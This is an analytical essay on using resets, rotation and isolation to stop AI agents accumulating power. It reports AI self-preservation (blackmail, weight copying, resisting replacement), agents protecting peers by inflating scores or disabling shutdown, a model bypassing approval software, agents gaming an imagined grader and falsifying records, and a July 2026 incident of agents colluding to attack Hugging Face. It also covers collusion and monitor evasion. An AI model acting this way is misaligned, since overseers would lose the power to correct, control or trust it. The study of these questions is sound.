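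METR concluded in its *Progress Report March* (2026) that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. But it judged that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. The agents were good at engineering work whose results are easy to check, and much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves.

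So these agents could probably have gained some independent power, though little that would survive a determined search. But a company has to suspect something before it investigates, and a small rogue deployment might run for some time before anyone does. The findings also describe agents from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

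METR also collected incidents from public reports, from companies that shared them privately and from its own tests. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Some kinds of overreach are directly relevant to independent power, such as breaking out of a restricted environment or acquiring resources the agent wasn't supposed to have. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

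METR's summary doesn't describe any company finding that its agents had accumulated resources across sessions. Given how much access METR had, this is some evidence that it wasn't happening on a large scale. But someone looking for power-seeking would probably overlook an access key that an agent created to finish a job and left behind, especially if they examined each session separately.

### Records that a reset destroys

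A reset can also erase the evidence of what an agent did. Pirch and colleagues class session history, tool output and log files as temporary state, which an agent's software can delete once the agent has finished responding. These are the files an investigator would want most. Of the four agents they studied, three had no logging of the kind operating systems provide, and the fourth had only some.

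A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR concluded that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent's equivalent is the reasoning it writes down as it works. If a company erases that text at the end of every session before anyone has read it, it could lose the best evidence of a plan.

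Keeping every log has drawbacks too. Ding and colleagues describe a conflict between auditing and deletion, since nobody can remove a customer's private data from a log that can't be altered. And if the agent can read its old logs, they become part of its persistent state, so a new instance could find the keys and plans that the reset was supposed to remove.

The company can avoid most of this by copying the records before each reset to a place that investigators can read but the agent cannot. It should also revoke any keys in the records and set a date for deleting private data. If the company wipes the agent before investigating, it may never learn which other keys, jobs or accounts to look for.

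## Replacing one AI instance with another

Replacing an AI instance with a new copy of the same model changes much less than replacing one general with another. The new copy has the same weights and so the same tendencies, and it may continue what the old one was doing. Switching to another developer's model is a bigger change, but some models argue harder against that kind of replacement.

### Why rotation works better on officers

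The case for rotation assumes that power grows with time in a post, that replacing the holder interrupts that growth, and that the successor doesn't share the predecessor's aims.

The first premise holds about as well for AI agents as for officers. The agent that manages the company's cloud accounts had more keys and scheduled jobs in its sixth month than in its first week, and the staff depended on it more.

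The second premise depends on carry-over, which is the share of a holder's accumulated power that passes to the successor. If every holder adds an amount of power g during a term, and a share k carries over at each change, the power at the end of a term climbs toward

g / (1 − k)

Suppose g is 10. If 10% carries over, a holder's total never rises much above 11. If 90% carries over, the total approaches 100, and if everything carries over, it grows without limit. A new general inherits the command but has to win over the troops again, so fairly little carries over. A new AI instance that reads its predecessor's notes and uses its keys starts with nearly everything the predecessor had.

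The third premise is true of most officers. A new general usually has different friends and ambitions, and little reason to continue a predecessor's plot. There are exceptions, such as when a ruler replaces one member of a faction with another. But two instances of the same model have the same weights, so if something in the weights led the first to hoard keys, the second has the same tendency. Rotation can remove what the first instance built up, provided the company also resets that instance's notes and keys, but it leaves any such tendency in place.

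A successor with the same weights may also be a poor inspector of its predecessor's work. Kaufman's forest rangers reported their predecessors' bad practices because they would otherwise share the blame. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model graded transcripts slightly more leniently when the testers said that Claude had written them.

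An instance's aims also depend on its context, however, so two instances with the same weights can pursue different goals. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, found that the main cause of scheming was an explicit long-term goal in the instructions. With such a goal, four models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases, and adding pressure made little further difference. If an agent's motive comes from its context, a new instance with a clean context won't have it, unless the motive came from the company's own instructions, which every new instance will also receive.

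### Messages to later instances

A plan can survive rotation if one instance writes it down and the next one follows it. Tests of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, found examples of both.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version of the model tried to undermine its developers' intentions by leaving hidden notes for future instances of itself. Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked. The tests were also quite artificial. Most included an instruction to pursue some goal "at any cost", and they used toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co." Anthropic thinks the results came largely from a fault in the early version, which obeyed harmful instructions too readily.

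In another test, Claude Opus 4 found fictional evidence that its developer was about to retrain it to do military work for Russia's Wagner group. It copied its weights to an outside server, then wrote a log explaining the decision to future instances. Anthropic acknowledges that this scenario stretched plausibility.

Claude Opus 4 was much more willing to continue an escape than to begin one. In one set of tests, it was told that it had already copied its weights out of Anthropic and was running on a rented server without permission, and it was pointed to a file of notes on its progress. It generally read the notes and carried on. Anthropic sees this as too much deference to the user, who was supposed to be an earlier instance of the same model.

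Rare misbehavior is more serious when instances follow notes left by earlier ones. Suppose one instance in 1,000 would start collecting keys for its own use. If the company runs 500 instances in six months, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will. Later instances that follow its notes could then continue collecting keys after it is replaced.

An AI instance can leave a message for later instances without plotting anything. When the software that approves commands stopped working, a near-final version of Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file. It then saved the method as a skill so that later instances could get around future outages. Anthropic found the model working around its safety software in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the aim was to finish the user's task. A company that replaced the instance but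 kept its skills would still have kept the workaround.

### Three kinds of replacement

The company could put a new instance of the same model in charge of its cloud accounts, move the current agent to a different job, or bring in a model from another developer. The table shows what each change interrupts if the company does nothing else.

| What the agent has | New instance of the same model | Same agent in another post | Another developer's model |
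|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Notes and skills | Pass to the successor | Move with the agent | Pass to the successor |
| Keys to the old post | Still work | Still work | Still work |
| Tendencies in the weights | Same | Same | Different |

Replacing an agent with a new instance of the same model interrupts less than any other replacement. It helps mainly when the problem is in the agent's context, such as an attacker's instruction or a mistaken belief that the agent keeps acting on.

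Moving an agent to another post resembles reshuffling officials, a policy associated with longer rule among autocrats. But unlike an official, an agent can take much of its power base with it. An agent moved from the cloud accounts to payroll will have access to both if nobody revokes its old keys. If the company fills the vacant post with another instance of the same model, agents with the same tendencies will hold both posts.

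Only a model from another developer brings different weights. Switching to one is the closest match to replacing one general with another, because a flaw peculiar to the first model probably won't be in the second. The two may still share flaws, since developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods. The new model could also follow a harmful plan in the notes it inherits, so someone should check them before it reads them.

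### Do models resist replacement?

The prospect of dismissal seems to provoke some officials into acting before they are removed. Several tests have looked for similar behavior in AI models, and the most contrived tests produced the most dramatic results.

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the change was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the replacement was more capable and shared its values, and more often when they implied that the replacement did not share its values.

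Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred legitimate ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% blackmail rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail someone in real work.

According to Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Anthropic later expanded the scenario into a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which models with more autonomy turned to blackmail and espionage when threatened with replacement. Results from newer models are harder to interpret. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

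A Google DeepMind study found that the earlier results came largely from prompts stressing the importance of the model's goal (as reported in Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without such language, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The DeepMind team also noted that businesses almost never write prompts like that.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a milder kind of resistance. They gave a model the test scores of two AI systems, the newer one slightly better on average, and asked whether to upgrade. The model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A model that considered only the evidence would give the same answer both times. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of 1,000 scenarios in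 which the model favored itself in both roles.

Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Biased models invented costs of switching when they were the system in use, and dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the newer system was less than two percentage points better. It persisted in a version of the test where the system in use was a known security risk.

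The models may just have been playing the part they were given. That would make the result less alarming, but a company that asked its agent whether to replace it would still get bad advice. The company could avoid most of this problem by asking a person, or a model that isn't being considered for the job.

Two models also objected less when the successor was closely related to them, and such a replacement would probably change the least. One Qwen model's self-preservation rate was 77%, but it fell to 68% when the prompt called the successor a fine-tuned version of the old model and rose to 81% when the prompt mentioned a competitor. When Migliarini and colleagues used real models and their published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time, although Claude had the stronger scores.

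Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its acceptance may reflect deference more than good judgment. That would make it easy to rotate, but a company would be unwise to rely on its opinion of a new product.

The best way to test whether replacement itself provokes resistance is to add or remove the threat of replacement while keeping the task the same. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had four models act as research assistants at a simulated AI company, where they could quietly do bad work while changing or monitoring an AI model. In some scenarios, that model was the assistant itself.

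Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. The last two often refused to help, but the threat of replacement didn't change how often they refused overall. Some of their reasons were reassuring, such as that an AI shouldn't help train itself without human oversight. It was less reassuring that they sometimes defended self-preservation as valid in certain circumstances.

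This is fairly good evidence that these models don't treat replacement the way officials treat dismissal. The main weakness is that the models could often tell the sabotage scenarios from real work when asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught.

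A model may also resist the replacement of other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues gave eight models tasks that, if done faithfully, would lead to another AI's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other AI, for example by inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown or copying its weights elsewhere. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when it knew of another AI and 1% of the time when it didn't.

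*Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the work with five of the models. The results mostly went in the same direction, but Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. Models were about as protective of human employees who might lose their jobs as they were of other AIs, so the behavior doesn't look like loyalty among AIs. It is still a good reason not to put one agent in charge of retiring another, especially if they have worked together.

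Anthropic's automated audit of newer models measures self-preservation, among other behaviors. In about 4,100 investigations, Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's main concern about what Mythos 5.1 did on its own initiative was that it sometimes bypassed steps that required human approval. The audit had limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, the conditions that would give an agent the most time and help to build up power.

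### Does an instance have anything to lose?

Rotation should be much safer with AI agents than with officers if an AI instance has no stake in continuing, because it would then have no reason to resist being replaced. A general who loses a command may lose income, status or even life, whereas an instance ends whenever its task does and has no obvious reason to mind.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) offers some support for this view. Longer prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while prompts with tighter constraints suppressed it in most of them. The paper attributes such talk to the large amount of human writing about survival, which the models imitate without wanting to live. Imitation can still do harm, because an agent that imitates a desperate employee can send a real threat if it has an email account.

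An agent could also have a reason to avoid being replaced even if it doesn't care about its own survival. If its goal is to cut the company's cloud bill by 30% this year, being switched off in March would interfere with that. The *SchemeArena* results on long-term goals fit this old argument about AI. The argument also implies that an agent should accept a successor that would finish the job, so rotating between instances of the same model should provoke little resistance, although it also achieves little. Claude Opus 4's blackmail fits the argument less well, because the model usually resorted to blackmail even when the successor shared its values.

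Training can also give a model something like a stake in its own continued operation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to treat that operation as worth preserving. One of them acted as a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note, but it recommended keeping itself available, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up and the risks of the change. It didn't refuse or deceive anyone. Since the tendency came from training, every instance of that model would have it.

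The help-desk assistant's argument is hard to dismiss because it could be correct, and the assistant may have more information than anyone else about the costs of a change. A company can judge such advice only if its staff have estimated those costs themselves.

A company has an advantage over a ruler because an AI instance learns that it will be replaced only if something in its context reveals this, whereas officials can see their colleagues losing their jobs. With current models, routine rotation seems unlikely to provoke anything like a coup. The risk is probably higher when an agent has a long-term goal, strong instructions to achieve it and advance notice of its removal.

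### Who controls the replacements?

Coup-proofing protects rulers whether or not they deserve it. Similarly, if a company or government can replace its AI agents at will, whoever controls the replacements becomes more powerful. This could be a serious problem if that person, rather than the agents, is the threat.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. Forethought, a research organization, points out that even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. It identifies three ways in which AI much more capable than today's could remove this check:

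- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties that pass safety tests.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

People can stop a coup by refusing orders. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. A ruler who dismisses such commanders takes a risk, because they have friends and troops, but an operator may take almost no risk by replacing an AI agent that refuses.

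The operator can also give a refused order to new instances until one complies. Suppose a model refuses an illegal order 90% of the time. If the operator gives the order to 20 new instances, and their answers are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one will comply. The operator doesn't have to tell any of them that the others refused. On a smaller scale, a finance director could do the same with an agent that won't pay a suspicious invoice.

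Shared weights make secret loyalties worse too. As Forethought notes, a few compromised systems could supply an entire AI workforce. The head of an AI company might also order its AI systems to build the same loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. Replacing instances, or even upgrading to the developer's next model, would then leave the loyalty in place. Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent providers, which would help for much the same reason as rotating between developers.

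Its other proposals would limit the power of the people in charge. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help insert secret loyalties. No single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, and important orders might need approval from several officials. Developers should record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training so others can check that nobody has altered them. In its later policy ideas, Forethought adds that governments should log all their use of AI and automatically report suspicious behavior to oversight bodies.

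Rotation rules could apply the same principle to replacement. A fixed term would prevent the operator from keeping a favored agent indefinitely or removing one early because it refused an order. But a strict fixed term would be dangerous if an agent started stealing credentials in its first week, because the operator couldn't remove it until the term ended.

A better rule might let any one authorized person stop an agent, but require two people who don't answer to each other to start its successor. Both would see why the first agent stopped, including any order it had refused, and check the fingerprint of the new model. The finance director could still switch off the agent that wouldn't pay the invoice, but couldn't quietly try another. Work might stop until both people agreed, which could be expensive if the agent keeps a website running.

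The rule doesn't bind an operator who can rewrite it. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but thinks one person couldn't remove others, such as government oversight and technically enforced terms of service. In the company's case, the AI vendor could hold one of the two approvals. Binding a head of state would be harder, because the same person may have power over the vendor, the auditors and the police.

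## Splitting AI agents into isolated or rival groups

Splitting work among AI agents can limit their power in two ways. Isolation keeps instances apart so that none can do much alone, while counterweights are instances placed to resist or report one another. Isolation failed in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep separate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to attack another company. The incident is weaker evidence about counterweights, because nobody had assigned any of the agents to stop the others.

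### Two ways to divide the work

Suppose the company with the cloud accounts puts one isolated instance in charge of its bills, another in charge of its user accounts and a third in charge of its servers. An instance trying to set up a secret server would need help from the other two, but it couldn't ask for it, use their keys or read their notes.

As a counterweight, the company could have a fourth instance read the logs and freeze any key that looks misused. The other three could then work together freely, as long as the fourth objects when something goes wrong. Unlike a presidential guard, an AI instance has no job to protect, so its training or instructions have to make it object.

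Isolating AI instances conflicts to some extent with having them monitor each other. A monitor has to read what the other instances produce, and anything it reads could contain a message meant to win it over. If the company cuts every link between instances, it removes that risk, but then no instance can notice what another is doing.

### Drexler's argument and the replies

Eric Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that the many people who worry about a single advanced AI system that does everything should pay more attention to the AI systems people have actually built, which are numerous and varied. He later proposed "open agencies", in which AI systems with different roles work together on a large task under human guidance. At the company, one system might propose changes to the servers, several others might look for faults in the proposal, and an engineer would choose.

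The systems might collude against the engineer, but Drexler argues that "collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided", where an oracle is an AI system that answers questions. To collude, the systems must have compatible goals, settle on the same plan and each predict that the others will go along with it. A designer can make this harder by training the systems differently, giving them different information and rewarding each for finding the others' mistakes. If four of five reviewers agree to hide a flaw and the fifth reports it, the engineer can check the report and the plan fails.

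One objection, posted under the name "Nate", was that splitting AI into services either makes each service too weak to matter or leaves one smart enough to pose the whole problem by itself. A language model apparently wrote it, since Drexler called its author "GTP-Nate". He replied that the objection confused two arguments, and that the one about collusion doesn't assume that any of the systems has limited intelligence. This seems right, though the objection still applies to anyone who hopes to make AI safe just by keeping each part simple.

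A more serious reply is that the checks that restrain people may not restrain AI systems. Large human conspiracies are fragile because they need many people, any of whom might talk. If each of 1,000 plotters has a 1% chance of talking, and they decide independently, somebody will almost certainly talk. But thousands of AI instances may make only a few independent decisions between them. If 1,000 copies of one model all decide the same way, the chance that any of them talks could be as low as 1%.

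Drexler could answer that this is a reason to use systems that really differ instead of copies. But only a few companies train the most capable models, so even a varied group might contain only three or four kinds. Small groups of people often strike deals, and small groups of models might too.

The second part of the reply applies even to systems that never collude. Monitoring depends on people being able to tell whether a warning is correct. If AI systems become much more capable than their overseers, training a monitor to raise alarms that people find convincing won't reward it for reporting an attack they couldn't recognize. And if several systems accused one another of plotting, their overseers might not be able to tell which was right. In Drexler's example, the engineer could check the flaw, but the argument is much weaker for work that people can't check.

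Human checks fail fairly often, so history is also less reassuring than the reply's starting point suggests. Stronger parties can also win without being united. The Spanish defeated the Aztecs even though Cortés fought other Spaniards during the conquest of Mexico.

### The July 2026 incident

The most detailed evidence on isolation is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, along with the messages the agents exchanged.

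OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own computing environment. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many agents had impossible tasks. About 95% of the agents involved in the incident were copies of an unreleased research model, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

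The agents all downloaded software from the same internal service. Some noticed traces of other agents there and worked out that they could use the service to leave messages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 6 | OpenAI replaces the shared service, which erases an earlier message board |
| July 7 | Testing restarts |
| July 8 | Agents set up two new boards, one of which becomes the main one |
| July 9 | The main board's founder hands its work to a successor |
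| July 10 | An agent finds working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 11 | Most agents active on the board join an attack on Hugging Face |
| July 12 | Many runs end at once, including those of all the attack's identified coordinators |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

The first two rows are perhaps the most relevant to resetting. Agents had been leaving messages on the service in June, and on July 4 their activity caused an outage. OpenAI then switched to a fresh copy of the service that contained nothing the earlier agents had written. Within a day of the restart, agents were communicating again. The new agents still shared a service they could write to, and many still had tasks they couldn't do alone.

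Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They invented ways to address one another, claim tasks and veto plans.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks. They could have passed immediately by submitting these answers, but they had concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI used no such grader, yet hundreds of agents spent days on joint projects to deceive it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects, because the agents hoped to find clues there about how the grading worked.

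### Successors, resets and sacrifices

The founder of the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget of computing time. The founder decided that the new agent could take over its research and sent it a file of notes. The new agent took a similar name and skipped work that the notes described as already done.

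While it was active, the successor sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had at some point received work traceable to it. A company that ends each instance after two weeks is relying on power not passing from one instance to the next, but here the agents passed it on without any operator arranging it.

Technical faults repeatedly reset some of the agents, wiping their recent memory and returning them to an earlier state, but their messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. Others started saving their notes on the board so they could recover them after a reset. METR estimated that the resets erased only about 3–4% of what the agents did after they found the board.

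The agents also persuaded one another to take risks for the group. Some experiments could ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the successor appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. One agent had promised to run such an experiment and then tried to delay it. Another told it that its own chances were already spoiled, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided to go ahead. METR isn't certain that it ran the experiment.

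In another case, an organizer told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed. One agent tried an experiment early on and never reported back, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat it. But agents didn't always put the group first. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments removed its own version minutes before it finished, because the risk to its task was too high.

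A possible drawback of fixed terms is that if an operator announces when each instance will end, other agents can find the ones that are about to finish. An agent close to the end of its run has little of its own task left to protect, which is why the recruiters looked for such agents. We can't tell from METR's evidence how large this effect is, because many of the volunteers also believed they had already failed.

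### Agents that joined and agents that refused

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents participated in total, and by early on July 12 they had reached private Hugging Face databases and code.

The agents' reasons for joining were mostly practical. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 expressed interest in learning about the grading and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An AI model produced these counts, and METR didn't have time to check them carefully.

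The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

METR describes a few exceptions:

- One agent judged that another was doing something malicious and decided to take no part.
- One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use credentials it had no right to.
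- One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

The veto comes closest to a working check on the agents in the report, because one agent stopped another from doing something harmful. But the agent that objected had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials, and it was enforcing a limit on how the group would carry out the attack, not trying to end it.

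No agent told a human. METR searched every transcript it had and found between three and six agents that considered telling one. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans, so the agents did not seem to be hiding from people in particular. They did work hard to mislead the grader they imagined, and at least 96 transcripts contain commands whose records an agent had falsified, all apparently as small tests. If the agents had no strong wish for secrecy, an easy way to contact a person might have prompted some reports. OpenAI could easily test this by running similar tasks with and without a reporting channel.

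### What stopped the attack

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process ended them, but it doesn't know what. All eleven agents it had identified as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity related to Hugging Face dropped sharply.

This is the best evidence from the incident that replacing or removing agents can work. A group that depends on a few organizers may struggle without them, as plotters in an army do when the ruler reassigns their leader. If an operator had deliberately ended the same runs a day earlier, the attack might not have gone nearly as far.

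But other factors besides the coordinators' departure could also explain the drop in activity. Hundreds of ordinary participants may have stopped too, which would have reduced activity even if every coordinator had stayed. The attack had also found nothing useful about the grading. The successor, for instance, seems to have lost interest when other agents found no link between Hugging Face and the test.

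The remaining agents also reorganized. On July 13, a different agent was coordinating work and introduced a way to sign messages so that nobody could impersonate it. That day, at least 19 agents adopted signatures, and agents gained administrator access to the service that hosted the board. The board outlasted the organizers, so newcomers could learn from it how to organize. After the period METR studied, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and learned to sign messages from the ones they found there.

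In the failed coups that De Bruin studied, someone was prepared to resist, but none of the July agents was. The agents were separate, but nobody had made any of them responsible for the others or given them a way to stop an attack. An army divided into a thousand platoons with the same outlook and a shared radio would have a similar weakness. Hugging Face, which had its own interests to defend, finally shut the agents out.

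### How much the incident tells us

The 90% figure covers only agents that had already spent hours working with the group. Tens of thousands of others ran in the same tests but don't appear in METR's main dataset, because OpenAI selected the transcripts by searching for use of the board. The figure therefore shows that most agents already in the group followed it into the attack, but not that most agents would join such a group.

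The circumstances were also unusual, because the agents had instructions to hack something, many couldn't succeed honestly, and tens of thousands of them started together. One researcher told METR that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some settings, which might explain why they took orders so readily. Nearly all the agents were copies of one research model, which METR couldn't run itself. An agent managing cloud accounts would usually have an achievable task and far fewer copies around it.

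METR's investigation covered only July 7 to 13 in detail, although OpenAI says that agents broke into more of its systems over the following week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was lost. AI agents did most of the analysis because there was far too much text for three people to read.

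Still, agents broke their isolation at least one other time. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents made to a programming wiki in May and June 2026. The agents swapped ways to evade OpenAI's safeguards. They also planned for a partial reset by leaving backup pages, named so that they would survive if somebody deleted pages in alphabetical order. Nobody noticed until late August.

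Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered. In *Import AI 472*, Clark (2026) expects more capable agents to become better at creating their own ways to communicate, which could help them form groups and develop their own goals. The point about goals is more speculative, since in July the agents' shared projects were still mostly aimed at passing their tests.

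### Meeting without being told where

Agents that have never communicated can still find one another if they make the same guess about where to look. Similarly, two strangers who have to meet in a city but can't arrange where or when might both go to the main train station at noon. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such choices, now known as Schelling points.

*More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a quiz. Each copy of a model had private notes with the answers to two of four questions. The answers were random numbers, so the missing ones couldn't have come from training. All the copies could edit a wiki, but it had no search or page list, so a copy could find a page only by typing its exact title. The instructions prohibited sharing answers and didn't mention that the other players were copies of the same model.

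The "collusion rate" is the share of missing answers that a copy got right after reading another copy's page. Across five models, it averaged 17% with two copies, 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. Copies of a model tended to pick similar page titles, so adding copies made it more likely that one had left the answer where another would look.

If each copy that holds an answer has a chance π of posting it under the title that a given reader will try, the chance that at least one of h such copies does so is

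1 − (1 − π)^h

With a π of 10%, the chance is 10% for one copy, 57% for eight and over 99% for 64. The measured rates rise more slowly, partly because π is zero when a reader looks under a title that nobody would choose. Tan and colleagues estimated these chances from two-copy games and used them to predict the results of larger games. For groups of up to 16, the predictions were typically within two percentage points of the measured rates.

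Larger groups mostly colluded more than predicted, because the copies reacted to what others had done. Of the Gemma 3 27B copies that received an answer after reading a page with 16 to 31 notes, 38% posted it, compared with 68% after a page with 32 to 63 notes. When Tan and colleagues gave a page from a 64-copy game to copies playing in pairs, the pairs' rate of posting rose from 20% to 63%. This resembles the agent that kept attacking Hugging Face because its peers were doing it.

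Dividing a job among more copies can make isolation less reliable. Sixteen copies that share one wiki have many more chances to make contact than eight pairs that each have their own. An operator would do better to limit how many copies can write to the same place.

A rule against sharing helped in some models and not in others. The table shows collusion rates with 16 copies.

| Model | With the rule | Without the rule |
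|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | About 0% | About 0% |

The rule reduced collusion in eight of the 14 models tested. Gemma colluded slightly more under it, perhaps because of how the rule changed the titles that copies chose. More capable models didn't collude more. Claude Opus 4.6 could evidently coordinate, since without the rule its copies settled on one page title and posted everything they knew. So the choice of model can matter a great deal, at least when copies gain so little by breaking the rule.

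The quiz is much simpler than real work, and only open models with up to 32 billion parameters played in the largest groups. But the quiz was harder than the real incidents in one respect, because the agents on the German wiki could look through lists of pages.

### Mixing models from different developers

If copies of a model meet because they think alike, using different models should keep agents apart. Tan and colleagues tested this by putting Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemma 3 27B on the same wiki. The title Qwen chose most often made up 51% of its choices, and Gemma never used it.

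The calculated chance of picking the same title was 30% for two copies of Qwen, 64% for two copies of Gemma and 5% for one of each. All 11 mixtures of the two models colluded less than the weighted average of the single-model groups, based on each model's share of the mixture.

The benefit shrank as the groups grew. An even mixture's collusion rate was 15 points below the average with four copies, 11 points below with eight and six points below with 16. The two models had formed separate communities, and each colluded about as much as a smaller group of that model alone. In a group of four Qwen and four Gemma copies, Qwen's rate was 40%, compared with 37% for four copies of Qwen alone.

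Comparing the mixture with an average also makes mixing look more useful than it might be to a company choosing a model. With 16 copies, Qwen alone colluded 62% of the time and Gemma alone 73%. The even mixture colluded about 61% of the time, so a company already using Qwen would have gained almost nothing by replacing half of its copies with Gemma. Switching entirely to a model that obeyed the rule would have helped far more.

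Mixing may be more useful when the agents need to agree on something complicated. Tan and colleagues cite work by Hayler and colleagues in which models coordinated less well with partners they hadn't met. In both kinds of test, though, the models could only guess what the others would do. Once they can exchange messages, different habits probably matter less, because one model can tell the other where to look. The two OpenAI models in the July incident used the same board, but they came from one developer, so the incident is weak evidence about models from rival companies.

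### Whether one model will report another

An AI meant to check other AIs has to report what it sees, but the models in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* sometimes protected other AI systems instead. They did so more often for systems that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99%, but also for systems they recognized had been uncooperative.

In some of these tests, one model graded another. Fortune (2026) reports that some graders pretended to be accurate when they thought people were watching, then altered the scores when they thought nobody was. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, said the model had learned about its relationship with the other system from documents it came across during the task.

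Using a grader from a different developer wouldn't remove this tendency, since the models that showed it came from six companies in the United States and China. But the operator can control what the grader is told. The models were told about past dealings with the other system, and their behavior depended on how those dealings had gone. A grader that sees only a list of actions, with no names or shared history, has less reason to take sides.

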